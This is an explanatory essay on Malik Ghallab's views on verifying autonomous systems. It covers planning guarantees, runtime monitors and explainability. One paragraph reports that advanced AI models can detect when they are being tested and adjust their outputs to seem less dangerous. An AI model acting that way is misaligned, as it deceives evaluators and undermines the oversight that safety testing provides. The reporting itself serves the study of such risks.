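# Malik Ghallab on verification, trust and human control of autonomous systems

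## Malik Ghallab's work and where he has set out his views

Malik Ghallab is a French researcher in robotics and artificial intelligence. His main field is automated planning, in which a program computes which actions to take, and in what order, from a model of what each action does. He is an emeritus research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and belongs to the robotics team of its Toulouse laboratory, LAAS-CNRS. Since 2019 he has also written and spoken about how far people can trust autonomous systems, meaning robots or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. This second body of work consists of only a position paper, an interview, a written-up lecture, some slides and a seminar abstract.

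Ghallab's planning research came first and is much larger. The author page for Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's *Automated Planning and Acting* credits him with over 200 scientific papers and 32 doctoral students. He has directed LAAS-CNRS and several French research programmes in AI, and was chief technology officer of Inria, the national institute for computer science. A shorter profile from LIG, the computing laboratory in Grenoble, lists his technical subjects as reasoning about action and time, algorithms for planning, and learning in robotics. In the later texts, he writes as a specialist about what engineers can prove about a planning program, but when he discusses jobs, weapons or the law, he reports other people's research and adds a judgement.

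He wrote three textbooks with Dana Nau, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Paolo Traverso of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento. *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice* came out in 2004 and *Automated Planning and Acting* in 2016. The third, *Acting, Planning and Learning*, came out in 2025, according to *Malik Ghallab*, LAAS-CNRS's page on his publications. The titles show a shift of interest toward acting, which joins planning in the 2016 title and comes first in the 2025 one. In 2017, Ghallab and his Toulouse colleague Félix Ingrand published a survey of deliberation in autonomous robots. They use "deliberation" to mean all the reasoning that connects a robot's goal to its movements.

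### The technical terms

One example, which does not come from Ghallab, is enough to explain the vocabulary. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards in a lockable drawer.

To plan, the robot's software needs a description of when each action is possible and what it changes. Loading is possible when the robot is in the pharmacy with an empty drawer, and afterwards the drawer holds the medicine. Riding the lift is possible when the robot is at the lift doors, and afterwards it is on another floor. Handing over is possible on the ward once the robot has read a nurse's badge, and afterwards the drawer is empty again. The planner receives the starting situation and the goal, which is that the nurse on the right ward has the medicine. It then searches for a sequence in which every action is possible when its turn comes and the last one achieves the goal.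 Here the robot would load the medicine, drive to the lift, ride it, drive to the ward, read the nurse's badge and hand over the medicine.

Nothing has moved yet. Acting means carrying out the plan, which involves choosing how to perform each step, monitoring it and reacting to events. "Drive to the lift" is one line in the plan, but in the corridor the robot has to choose a route and a speed and steer around a trolley. If the lift is out of order, the software has to detect this and either find another way to perform the step or call the planner again from the new situation. Deliberation covers all of this reasoning, including what the system learns from one delivery to the next.

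The goal itself comes from the hospital. Ghallab (2024) extends this point to AI in general in *AI Principles*, the slides of a talk on education in Rabat. He divides intelligence into choosing one's goals and acting as well as possible to reach them, and holds that AI can help only with the second. Beside this, he quotes Aristotle: "We deliberate not about ends, but means."

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated specification. Suppose the hospital's rule is that, outside the pharmacy, the drawer opens only on the right ward and only after the robot has read a badge. A crude model of the robot has four places (pharmacy, corridor, lift, ward), a drawer that is open or locked, and a badge that the robot has or has not read, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. Five of them break the rule. In four, the drawer is open in the corridor or the lift, with or without a badge read,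 and in the fifth it is open on the ward with no badge read. A program can begin at the starting state, follow every action the robot could take, and list every state the robot can reach. If none of the five is on the list, the rule holds for every possible run of the model, including runs nobody would have thought to test.

This is a simple example of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a model of a system. A realistic model has far more states, and much of the research is about how to handle so many.

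Validation, by contrast, means checking whether the specification and the system suit the real need and setting. The robot could pass the check above and still serve the hospital badly. The patient may have changed wards that morning, or the nurses may lend one another their badges. The wheels may slip on a wet floor, leaving the robot two metres from where its software places it. The proof doesn't cover these cases because it holds only under certain environment assumptions. These are the conditions in the surroundings that must be true for a guarantee to apply, such as each nurse keeping their own badge or the wheels gripping the floor.

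Ghallab (2023), in *GPT et les grands modèles du langage en Intelligence Artificielle*, makes the same distinction for programs that reason from formal knowledge, a kind of system he has worked on for decades. One can prove such a program correct relative to the knowledge people have given it, but if that knowledge is wrong or incomplete, the program will not be correct about the real world. He adds that, under certain assumptions, engineers can also verify and validate the knowledge, which gives the proof better support.

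### From the 2019 paper to the 2026 seminar

The earliest of the public texts is *Responsible AI: Requirements and Challenges*, which LAAS-CNRS lists as a 2019 article in the journal *AI Perspectives*. It is a position paper, with no experiments or proofs. Ghallab asks how to direct research towards socially useful applications and how to limit the risks of AI, which he sorts into the safety of critical applications, the security and privacy of individual users, and harm to society. He calls for better verification under the first heading and for systems that explain themselves under the second. He also discusses biased decision tools, manipulation, employment and military uses at length, and states that AI researchers share responsibility for what their field produces.

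In October of the same year he gave an interview to the CNRS's magazine, CNRS Le Journal, titled *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*. The occasion was the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October, which Ghallab organised with Bertrand Braunschweig, then director of Inria's research centre at Saclay. President Emmanuel Macron had announced the plan for such a conference a year earlier, partly to inform the work of a future international body on AI. Ghallab acknowledges that the choice of Paris also served a national purpose, because France wanted a position in AI technology, research and economic development, and a reputation for responsible AI.

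The forum brought together about 450 participants from 24 countries, about 150 of them as speakers. Most came from universities and research institutes, and the rest included people from companies, civil society groups and government bodies. The forum aimed to build a consensus among engineers, natural scientists and scholars in the humanities and social sciences on the responsible development of AI. Half of the programme covered uses of AI for the United Nations' development goals, such as health, education and the environment, and the other half covered how to assess and contain the risks.

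The forum was also meant to help launch the Global Partnership on AI, a proposed organisation of governments and experts. Officials had discussed the idea at G7 meetings in Montreal in 2018 and Biarritz in 2019, and its future members were due to meet during the forum. Ghallab told CNRS Le Journal that the partnership would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but would run differently. It would have a permanent secretariat, probably supported by an organisation such as the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), a council of member countries, a steering committee, and working groups that would start with the forum's recommendations. The partnership was founded in June 2020, with its secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI and kept its name.

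The interview contains little about verification, but it covers Ghallab's other main concern, when a society should accept a technology. He says that the number of people who take up a technology is not a sufficient measure of its social acceptability, which also depends on long-term effects on people, culture, social cohesion and the environment. He concedes that knowledge of those effects is sometimes patchy, so he favours research, education, public debate, observation of what the systems do, and trials before large-scale deployment. He also wants governments to apply the precautionary principle where necessary, as they already do for other technologies. His remarks are brief and general, as one expects of an organiser speaking to a magazine in the week of the event, but they closely match the position paper. Two years later Ghallab and Braunschweig edited a volume of essays, *Reflections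 on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity*.

The longest of the texts began as a lecture on large language models that Ghallab gave to the Toulouse academy of sciences and letters on 16 November 2023. These models, which underlie ChatGPT and similar services, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The written note is later than the talk, since it discusses results from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and LAAS-CNRS lists it as a 2024 report. It may therefore include material that was not in the talk.

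Most of the note explains to non-specialists how language models work and where they fail. Ghallab also compares language models with knowledge-based systems, a family that includes classical planners and connects to his own research. Language models are versatile, adapt to new fields and take instructions in ordinary language, but they are opaque and unreliable. Knowledge-based systems are narrow and their knowledge must be specified by hand, but people can follow their reasoning and prove it correct. Ghallab finds the abilities of language models desirable and points to research that tries to combine the two approaches.

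Some of the note's technical catalogue is out of date. For example, it lists the lack of an easy link to specialised software among the practical limits of language models, but today's models routinely call such software. The last four pages or so turn to ethics. Ghallab doubts that engineers can build human values into machines, doubts even more that machines can make moral choices, and writes that responsibility for the design, use and deployment of AI remains with people. The record of his views on the subject is thin, and those few paragraphs are the fullest statement of them.

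The Rabat slides date from May 2024, between the lecture and the seminar. They are mainly about teaching, and their only material on safety is a short list of current weaknesses: unreliable and faulty models, narrow and brittle knowledge, and no indication of how likely a given statement is to be true. The slides are also poor evidence of Ghallab's argument, since the reasoning was in the talk.

The most recent item is a seminar, *The Alignment Problem in AI*, at LAAS-CNRS on 20 February 2026 (Ghallab, 2026). Alignment means making a machine's behaviour consistent with human goals and values. Ghallab divides the problem into two parts. The first is safety and security issues, which other technical systems also have but which he considers special in AI because the machines learn, interact with people in natural ways, have advanced cognitive abilities and are hard to control. The second is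 ethical, and he thinks autonomous AI agents have made it more critical. The talk was to illustrate the safety and security issues and possible ways to mitigate them. He calls ethical alignment an "open problem" in the abstract.

Ghallab had an hour and a half for the seminar, which was held at the laboratory and over a public video link. The only public record is a three-sentence abstract; the laboratory's page has no slides or recording. The abstract shows how Ghallab frames alignment in 2026, but not which mitigations he recommended, how well he thinks they work, or whether he has changed his mind since the lecture note. He may publish more. LAAS-CNRS already lists a preprint, dated 2027, with a title about whether science should be neutral or engaged.

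Across these texts, Ghallab wants engineers to verify autonomous systems much more thoroughly, though he expects many to be deployed before the methods are ready. He wants the systems to be able to explain their assumptions, limits and decision criteria in terms their users understand. He also holds that people remain responsible for designing, deploying and using these systems, however good verification becomes.

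## His case for verifying autonomous systems and making them explain themselves

Ghallab begins his safety argument in *Responsible AI*, the 2019 position paper, with the places where engineers now use AI: prostheses and surgical devices, driverless vehicles and traffic control, energy and water networks, and surveillance and defence systems. Mistakes there can kill people or do great economic or environmental damage.

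Ghallab names aeronautics and invasive medical devices among the few industries that have to meet very strict certification rules. Elsewhere, a manufacturer may only have to describe its product informally and declare that it conforms to the relevant standards. He thinks this may not be enough for AI, because many AI models are complex and opaque, and all the hardware and software components in a large system are hard to trace. The hospital robot that carries medicines is an example, though not Ghallab's. If its camera supplier changes the camera's software, the robot may start to mistake a glass door for an open corridor, while the manufacturer's declaration stays the same.

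He also thinks too few people study the risks. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity*, Braunschweig and Ghallab (2021) partly attribute this to weak incentives in research and industry. They cite a survey of 2,360 large companies in which 13% of those adopting AI were acting to mitigate its risks.

Ghallab concludes that researchers must extend verification and validation to AI, and that industry must then use the resulting methods. He accepts formal methods, simulation and testing for this. With these methods, engineers should be able to state formally the assumptions about its environment that a system depends on, specify what it is expected to do and where its limits lie, and determine properties such as its reliability, its probability of error and its sensitivity to uncertain data. For the hospital robot, a limit might be that it cannot carry refrigerated drugs, and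 one property to measure would be how often the badge reader accepts the wrong badge.

### Why a good test record is not enough

A short calculation, which is not in Ghallab's paper, shows that running a system and counting its failures can tell us little about its probability of error when failures are rare.

If a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). If r were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n hours with no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of less than one failure per million hours, they need about three million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would take about 342 years. A thousand robots would take about four months, but a single failure would raise the total required to about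 4.7 million hours.

Some industries aim for far fewer failures than one per million hours. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, the computer scientists Sifakis and Harel (2023) give one failure per billion flight hours as the level of confidence for aircraft. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours.

The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service and that the software stays the same. Sifakis and Harel doubt the first assumption for driverless cars, whose safety case often relies on simulated miles. They argue that not all simulated miles are equally informative and that developers need to explain how simulated miles relate to real ones. They also point out that manufacturers can now change critical software remotely, and strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again after each change.

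The largest AI models pose a further difficulty because, as O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness*, the most advanced ones are increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them. Some can then adjust their outputs and appear less dangerous than they are, in which case even a very long test may not show how they behave in use. Monitoring them in use may not fully make up for this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

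### The four open problems

Ghallab writes that verification and validation are well advanced for systems that work in closed, well-modelled environments. Autonomous systems, however, often work in open environments, among people and objects that nobody listed in advance. He names four research problems that follow from this.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent view of all four. This survey of the field grew out of a June 2024 workshop with 30 participants, largely researchers in formal methods and robotics. It presents these specialists' views and 11 case studies, and is not a systematic review of published results.

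The problem is how to quantify uncertainty formally, taking account of the data and models behind the system. Ghallab mentions medical diagnosis. Suppose a program reads a hundred chest scans at one hospital and gives each a 90% probability of pneumonia. If about ninety of the patients have the disease, the figure is reliable there. At another hospital, with an older scanner and younger patients, only sixty might have it, and the program would still report 90%.

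Engineers can already use probabilistic model checking, in which a program calculates how likely a bad outcome is from the probabilities someone supplies for each step. Finding the right probabilities is harder, especially for perception, and here Farrell and colleagues report the least progress. Developers usually measure performance on the data they used for development and testing, with no guarantee that it represents the real world. A single error rate can also hide how serious the errors are. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign stops unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph sign may drive into traffic.

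Monitoring has advanced the most. Ghallab asks how a running system can check that its assumptions about its environment still hold, and how it can adapt when they do not. The hospital robot could compare the distance its wheels have turned with the distance its laser measures, and stop if the two differ by more than a few centimetres. Farrell and colleagues describe working examples of such monitors. In one, engineers wrote 20 requirements for an existing system that grasps space debris with a robotic arm. They proved some properties before running the software and used monitors to check others during operation. The monitors could detect faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. Physical tests also exposed problems with requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

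A monitor has to raise the alarm in time. Sifakis and Harel describe a design in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the monitor detects a violation. If the hospital robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs almost 1.9 metres to stop. A monitor that reacts only when a person is one metre away would therefore act too late.

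Stopping is also easier than what some systems must do. In another of the case studies, engineers worked on a drone that has to find its way back and land safely if it loses its signal in an underground mine. Farrell and colleagues expect systems that monitor and verify themselves to take more than 20 years to develop.

Composition means deriving the properties of a whole system from those of its parts, including black boxes whose workings engineers cannot inspect. A common approach is to write down what each part assumes and what it guarantees. The robot's steering software might guarantee that the robot stays clear of walls, assuming that its estimated position is right to within 20 centimetres. The positioning software might guarantee that accuracy, assuming that the wheels grip. Together, the two guarantees mean that the robot stays clear of walls as long as the wheels grip. If the positioning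 software is a neural network with no proven limit on its error, the argument fails because the 20-centimetre accuracy is not guaranteed.

Researchers have applied this approach to a rover, using a different verification technique for each of four components. Farrell and colleagues still regard the general problem as largely unsolved. Engineers have no agreed way to combine a proof about one component, a simulation of another and a field test of a third into one level of confidence. A system can also fail even when each of its parts works correctly. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop together. Each car obeys the right-of-way rule, so all four wait for one another indefinitely.

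The remaining problem Ghallab raises is that some systems keep learning after engineers have verified them. If the hospital robot learns from each delivery which routes are quickest, the program choosing its routes on Friday is no longer the one engineers verified on Monday. Much of the progress that Farrell and colleagues report concerns neural networks that have finished training. Several tools can check whether such a network meets a specification, and researchers compare these tools in a regular competition.

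Another technique, adding a shield, comes closer to what Ghallab asks for. A shield is a program that blocks, during training and use, any action that would break a stated safety rule. The rule then holds whatever the system learns, as long as the shield's model of the environment is correct. Such models are still difficult to build for realistic settings.

### New foundations or a narrower target

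Ghallab writes of extending existing methods, but Sifakis and Harel doubt that these methods can be extended far enough. They hold that formally verifying the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible, and that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole system. One of their reasons is undecidability, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question of a certain kind. This problem already affects systems with an arbitrary number of quite simple components.

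Ghallab concedes such limits too. He mentions long-known restrictions on what computers can decide or can compute in reasonable time, and a newer undecidability result about learning. These results do not fully support Sifakis and Harel's conclusion, because they only rule out a method that works for every system. Engineers may still be able to prove a useful property of twelve particular robots in one warehouse.

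Testing whole systems is difficult because rare failures take a very large number of tests to detect. Sifakis and Harel propose choosing tests by type of situation. If two traffic scenarios are equivalent for a safety rule, one test can stand for both, and perhaps for thousands of others. But deciding which scenarios are equivalent requires a rigorous model of the roads, the vehicles and the rules. Software testers can measure how much of a program's code their tests have exercised, but it is unclear what the equivalent measure would be for an autonomous system. This is one reason Sifakis and Harel call for a new scientific foundation, which they name Autonomics. Until it exists, they favour designs that combine machine learning with conventional models, and suggest limiting the ambition for total autonomy.

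In *Verifiable Autonomy* (2015), Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, proposes verifying the decisions a system makes, not their outcomes. He divides the software into an agent, which holds explicit beliefs and goals and chooses what to do, and ordinary control software, which steers and brakes. He concentrates formal verification on the agent, using a program that explores every path the agent's code can take. Engineers test or monitor the control software and test the whole system in practice.

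Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, applies this to a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. Engineers could prove that the robot will always try to wake the person when it believes there is a fire. The proof covers only what the robot believes and tries to do, so it would still hold if the smoke detector were broken or the robot were stuck behind a chair, though the person might not wake up.

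Fisher's method therefore covers the judgement that a human carer, pilot or driver used to exercise, but most of the error rates on Ghallab's list need other methods. It also requires a separate decision program with explicit reasons, which a car controlled by one large neural network does not have. Where the method applies, it gives certainty about choices that testing could only sample. Fisher tentatively adds that people should never fully rely on a component that nobody has formally verified, which is stricter than anything Ghallab asks for.

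### What a system should be able to explain

Fisher's agent can also record its reasons. Ghallab wants systems to give reasons too, though he raises this under the risks to individual users rather than under safety. He also expects a program that helps people make decisions to justify each answer.

He thinks people often overlook the need for a system to explain its decision criteria. A decision is almost always rational relative to some criterion, and the user may not share it. Suppose a program compares two treatments for a patient. Surgery gives an 80% chance of surviving five years but means several months of recovery, while a drug gives a 75% chance and lets the patient stay at home. A program built to maximise five-year survival will recommend surgery, but a patient who cares most about the coming year may reasonably prefer the drug. Explaining how it arrived at 80% and 75% won't tell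 the patient why it ranked surgery first, so the program also has to state that it ranked the treatments by five-year survival alone.

This part of Ghallab's case is strong because better verification would not remove the problem. Engineers could prove that the program always picks the treatment with the higher survival rate, and it would still give this patient the wrong advice. Ghallab also notes that the public tends to assume a machine's recommendations are "rational", so users may not think to ask what criterion it uses.

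Braunschweig and Ghallab also ask how people can anticipate failure and take back control when a system operates outside its intended scope. Explaining the system's limits can help. For example, a nurse who knows that a robot's makers assumed dry floors has a reason to stop it after a spill.

How easily engineers can provide explanations depends on the system's design. Fisher's agent records the options it considered and its reasons for choosing among them, so engineers can let users ask it "why did you do that?" Farrell and colleagues describe a similar approach in DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments. DAISY applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and other details, and suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Clinicians can examine its reasoning and make the final decision. The developers have not yet evaluated it with real patients.

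None of this shows that explanations help people judge when to rely on a system. Farrell and colleagues say that explanations can improve users' understanding, support their trust and help investigators trace faults, but they report no experiments on reliance, and Ghallab cites none. A clear explanation of a wrong answer may persuade someone to accept it, so more trust is not always better. An experiment could test this by giving people both right and wrong recommendations, some with explanations and some without. Explanations would be helping if they led people to reject more of the wrong recommendations and still accept the right ones.

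### Deployment before the methods are ready

Sifakis and Harel describe a group who want to deploy autonomous systems without waiting for better verification, accepting the risks because the benefits will be so great. In an invented example of their argument, human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region where driverless cars would kill 80. Each year of delay would then mean 20 more deaths, even though the cars are far from perfect.

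Ghallab replies that such gains are still difficult to quantify. This is a good answer to anyone who asserts the figure of 80 without support. To justify that figure, a developer needs evidence about failure rates, which better verification and testing would help provide. But his reply does not show that the gain is zero. If the cars are safer, waiting for certainty means more deaths, and Ghallab does not estimate how many.

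He adds that the public accepts harm caused by machines much less readily than harm caused by human error. Sifakis and Harel also believe this, though neither paper offers survey evidence. This attitude may explain why people would reject a system that causes fewer deaths, but the extra deaths under human drivers are no less serious. Attitudes may also be changing. Farrell and colleagues see the public starting to accept driverless cars in certain cities, in fairly controlled conditions, although accidents still happen.

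The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Ghallab does not ask developers to wait until researchers solve all four problems. He expects that "many deployments will certainly take place" before then. Meanwhile, he wants the designers and users of critical systems to know the open problems, the limits of current techniques and the available ways to reduce the risk, and to be vigilant when deployment is rapid.

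He does not say what vigilance requires in practice. In his safety argument, he gives no error rate above which a system should stay out of use and does not say who should decide, although elsewhere in the paper he supports regulation and social trials before deployment. A hospital would have to work out the details itself. It could tell the nurses which conditions the manufacturer has tested, record every time a monitor stops the robot, and give a named person the authority to withdraw it.

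## What automated planning can guarantee about a robot's behaviour

Ghallab points out in his lecture note that a reasoning system can be proved correct only relative to the knowledge people have given it. Planners are the reasoning systems he knows best. How useful such a proof is for a robot depends on what that knowledge contains and how much of the robot's behaviour it leaves out.

### What a proof about a plan covers

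A planner works with states, which list the facts that hold at one moment, and with actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. In the slides for the first chapter of the 2025 textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) writes the state that results from taking action a in state s as s′ = γ(s, a). A plan is valid if the first action's preconditions hold at the start, each later action's preconditions hold in the state its predecessor produces, and the last state satisfies the goal.

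Quartey (2026) uses the instruction "bring the red book on the table to the sofa" in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University dissertation on verifiable robots. The plan is to approach the table, pick up the book, approach the sofa and place the book. To pick up the book, the robot needs a free gripper and the book within reach, and approaching the table puts the book within reach. The robot is then holding the book, so it can place the book at the sofa when it gets there. Finding a plan can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through its steps.

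Engineers can also prove that a planning program is sound, meaning that every plan it returns would pass this check, or complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. They can check every state a plan passes through against a safety rule.

None of this tests whether γ is right. If the book is too heavy for the gripper, the knowledge is wrong, and the robot fails at the second step of a valid plan. If a glass is standing on the book and the model doesn't include glasses, the knowledge is incomplete, and the robot delivers the book as the proof guaranteed but breaks the glass.

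Some researchers state the conditions their plans depend on. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) put a small model checker inside a robot's code. A model checker searches the possible runs of a model for one that breaks a stated rule. The rule here is roughly that no sequence of manoeuvres gets past the obstacle, so the run that breaks it is the plan. They assume that errors in the robot's movements and noise in its laser scanner stay within set limits, and that the surroundings stay still, which is no longer true if someone walks in front of the robot.

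### From what an action does to how the robot does it

A descriptive model uses an action's preconditions and effects to predict what the action will change. To pick up a real book, the robot also needs an operational model, a program for finding the book, choosing a grasp, closing the gripper and reacting if the book slips. Robots usually have both. The planner uses the descriptive model and the robot runs the operational one, so a proof about the plan guarantees little about the program that moves the arm.

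Ghallab and his co-authors connect this gap to safety in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2021). They write that safety-critical uses, such as self-driving cars and robots working beside people, require a guarantee that the two models are consistent, and that this is difficult to verify. Their solution is to let the planner reason with the operational programs directly.

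RAE, the Refinement Acting Engine, is the part that acts. People write methods for it, each a program for doing a task in one particular way. In the paper's search-and-rescue example, a ground robot that needs supplies can drive back to base or get them from the nearest robot that has medicine. When a task arrives, RAE observes the current state, picks a method whose preconditions hold and works through it line by line. If a line is an action, RAE starts it and checks on it until it finishes, while continuing with any other tasks. If a line is a smaller task, RAE picks a method for that too.

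When an action fails, RAE abandons the method and looks for an untried one that is possible in the current state. It cannot go back to an earlier state, because the robot has already changed the world. If no method remains, RAE returns to the larger task and tries another method for it. It reports failure when it runs out of methods for the original task.

On its own, RAE takes the methods in a fixed order. A planner called UPOM can advise it by simulating them. UPOM starts from a simplified copy of the current state, runs a method's program and draws a random outcome for each action. If a grasp works nine times in ten, it fails in about a tenth of the simulations, and a failed simulation scores zero. UPOM tries each method once and then keeps choosing the one with the highest value of

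Q(m) + C √(log N / N(m)),

where Q(m) is the average score of method m so far, N(m) is how often UPOM has simulated it, and N is the number of simulations for the task. The second term is large for methods with few simulations, so one unlucky draw does not rule a method out. The constant C sets how much weight this gets. When the simulations are finished or the robot cannot wait any longer, RAE takes the method with the best average. It consults UPOM again at each smaller task, starting from a fresh observation.

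Patra and colleagues prove that UPOM's choice converges on the best method as the number of simulations grows without limit. The proof assumes that simulations can run to any depth and that nothing changes except through the robot's own actions. The best method is the one with the highest expected score. People choose the score, which can be the probability of success or efficiency (1 divided by the cost if the method succeeds and 0 if it fails).

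To take an example that is not in the paper, suppose one method always works and costs 10, while another works 80% of the time and costs 4. Their expected efficiencies are 0.1 and 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2, so UPOM converges on the method that fails one time in five. If the score were the probability of success, UPOM would converge on the method that always works. The theorem therefore guarantees a good choice by a stated criterion, and an accident counts against a method only if someone has included it in the score. This is another reason for Ghallab's demand that systems make their decision criteria explicit.

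### Simulated and physical trials

Patra and colleagues tested the system in five simulated settings: search and rescue, exploration, fetching objects, moving objects through doors, and packing orders in a warehouse. They generated 50 problems for each setting and ran each one 50 times, for a total of 12,500 runs per configuration. With only five simulations per decision, RAE was noticeably more efficient and retried far less often. The share of tasks it completed rose more gradually, up to 250 simulations. Planning helped most where one bad choice could make a task impossible, for example when a robot runs out of charge far from its charger.

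Performance in the warehouse dropped slightly when the number of simulations rose to 250, apparently because simultaneous tasks interfered with one another. RAE has no built-in way to manage such conflicts, so whoever writes the methods has to manage them. Patra and colleagues say that formally verifying properties such as freedom from deadlock needs more research.

These results show that looking ahead improves decisions when the model is good. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when the model is bad, because the acting was also simulated and the planner used exactly the same description of the state as the acting engine. The robots met events that UPOM does not simulate, such as bad weather and debris, but they had no real cameras or grippers.

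Five years later, Lima, Vinci and colleagues, again including Ghallab, tested RAE and UPOM on a physical robot with wheels, one arm and a camera (*Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot*, 2025). The robot had to find four objects on two tables and take them to a third, sometimes with a box that could carry several at once. UPOM ran 100 simulations per decision, which took about a second. The robot scored more for collecting valuable objects early.

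| Trial | Objects collected | Score | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box available | 4 of 4 | 47.45 | 500 s |
| No box | 4 of 4 | 32.09 | 549 s |
| Objects spread out | 2 of 4 | 27.69 | 359 s |
| Arm stopped by a tangled cable | 3 of 4 | 27.49 | 396 s |
| Navigation failed | 3 of 4 | 35.83 | 453 s |
| Object not detected | 3 of 4 | 32.73 | 425 s |

RAE coped well with failures it could detect. After the robot failed three times to reach one table, RAE sent it to another, and the robot later returned to the first table and collected objects there. When a cable caught on the arm and triggered the emergency stop, RAE kept retrying until an operator freed the cable.

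Four of the five objects that the robot left behind in the six trials were ones it had not detected. In the last trial, the vision software's confidence that it saw the mustard stayed below the threshold of 0.5, so the mustard never entered the robot's description of the world and RAE ignored it. Lima and colleagues say that such cases remain unhandled and would need a different kind of model.

The study had only one run per condition and none without the planner, so it does not show how much UPOM helped. It does show that the gap between model and reality has moved to the basic actions. The planner and the robot now share the same methods, but the planner still simulates each basic action using costs and probabilities that experts supply. Lima and colleagues accept that these estimates may be inaccurate and ask only that they be realistic enough to compare the options. That may be enough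 for choosing between two tables, but saying how often the robot will drop something requires more accurate figures.

### Schedules that work whatever the delays

Some guarantees concern time. Suppose a robot takes between 5 and 10 minutes to drive to a ward, depending on how busy the corridors are, and the handover must start 1 to 3 minutes after it arrives. If the hospital fixes the start time in advance, no choice works for every possible arrival, because a robot that arrives at minute 5 must start the handover by minute 8, while one that arrives at minute 10 cannot start before minute 11. A robot that observes when it arrives and then waits 2 minutes will always start the handover within the required window.

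*Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (2011) defines a plan as dynamically controllable if there is a strategy that the robot can build step by step from the events it has observed so far. The strategy must meet every constraint for all the durations the model allows.

Now suppose the robot must call a nurse 1 to 3 minutes before it arrives. For a 5-minute drive it must call between minutes 2 and 4, and for a 10-minute drive between minutes 7 and 9. At minute 4 it still cannot tell these two drives apart, so no strategy works for both. If it passes a door exactly 2 minutes from the ward and can detect this, it can call the nurse at the door, and the plan becomes dynamically controllable.

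Earlier tests for this property assumed that the robot could observe every event whose timing it did not control. Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and Ingrand dropped this assumption in their 2016 paper, *Which Contingent Events to Observe for the Dynamic Controllability of a Plan*. They gave a first procedure for testing plans in which some events are invisible to the robot, and an algorithm that chooses which observable events it should watch for, using extra sensing actions, to make the plan controllable. In the example, the algorithm would select the door. They also showed how to build the procedure and the algorithm into a planner that handles time constraints. A 2023 follow-up, *Dynamic Controllability of Temporal Plans in Uncertain and Partially Observable Environments*, treats such plans as intermediate between those in which the robot can observe none of the uncertain events and those in which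 it can observe all of them.

Bit-Monnot and colleagues present this as a planning problem, so its use for safety is an inference. A designer could use such a test to find out which sensors a robot needs before building it, which would help with the monitoring problem Ghallab raised three years later. The guarantee still depends on the durations in the model. If the handover must also start within 12 minutes of departure, the plan works for every drive of up to 10 minutes but fails for a drive of 11½ minutes.

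### Language models and checked proofs

All these guarantees require someone to write the model, which can take a lot of work. In his note, Ghallab reproduces an exchange in which GPT-4 explains how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It puts the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and lays the laptop on top of them. Ghallab finds the plan logical, despite some silly remarks about the nail in GPT-4's answer. For the same task, a classical planner would first need a formal description of the objects' shapes, weights and rigidity.

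This is the background to Ghallab's contrast between broad but unreliable language models and narrow but provable knowledge-based systems. The contrast was fair for the models of 2023–24, though he already mentions one exception, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. It wrote its proofs in a formal language, in which a program can check every step, and trained only on proofs it could show were valid. It reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

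A learned system can produce work that meets the formal standard Ghallab associates with knowledge-based systems. AlphaProof's neural network is still opaque, but nobody has to trust it, because the proof checker would reject a faulty step regardless of its source. The same division of labour suits robots, since a language model could propose a plan from a spoken request and a simple program could check each action's preconditions before the robot moves. This supports Ghallab's call to combine learned and knowledge-based approaches, and weakens the idea that engineers must choose between broad capability and formal proof.

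Checking a robot's plan guarantees less than checking a mathematical proof. An Olympiad problem lies entirely within mathematics, so no measurement can contradict a correct proof. A plan is checked only against the action model. If that model omits the fact that eggs roll, the checker will approve GPT-4's stack even though the laptop will fall.

### The right plan for the wrong instruction

Even with an accurate model, the goal may be wrong. Quartey distinguishes between whether a robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture still matches reality. A proof that a plan reaches its goal does not show that the robot understood the user.

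In the book example, the user might add that the robot must keep off the rug. If the software translates the request as "the book is on the sofa", a plan that crosses the rug meets the specification even though it disobeys the user. As Quartey notes, a goal that describes only the final state does not capture every constraint on how the robot gets there. Formal languages can express such constraints, but the user's words still have to be translated into them correctly.

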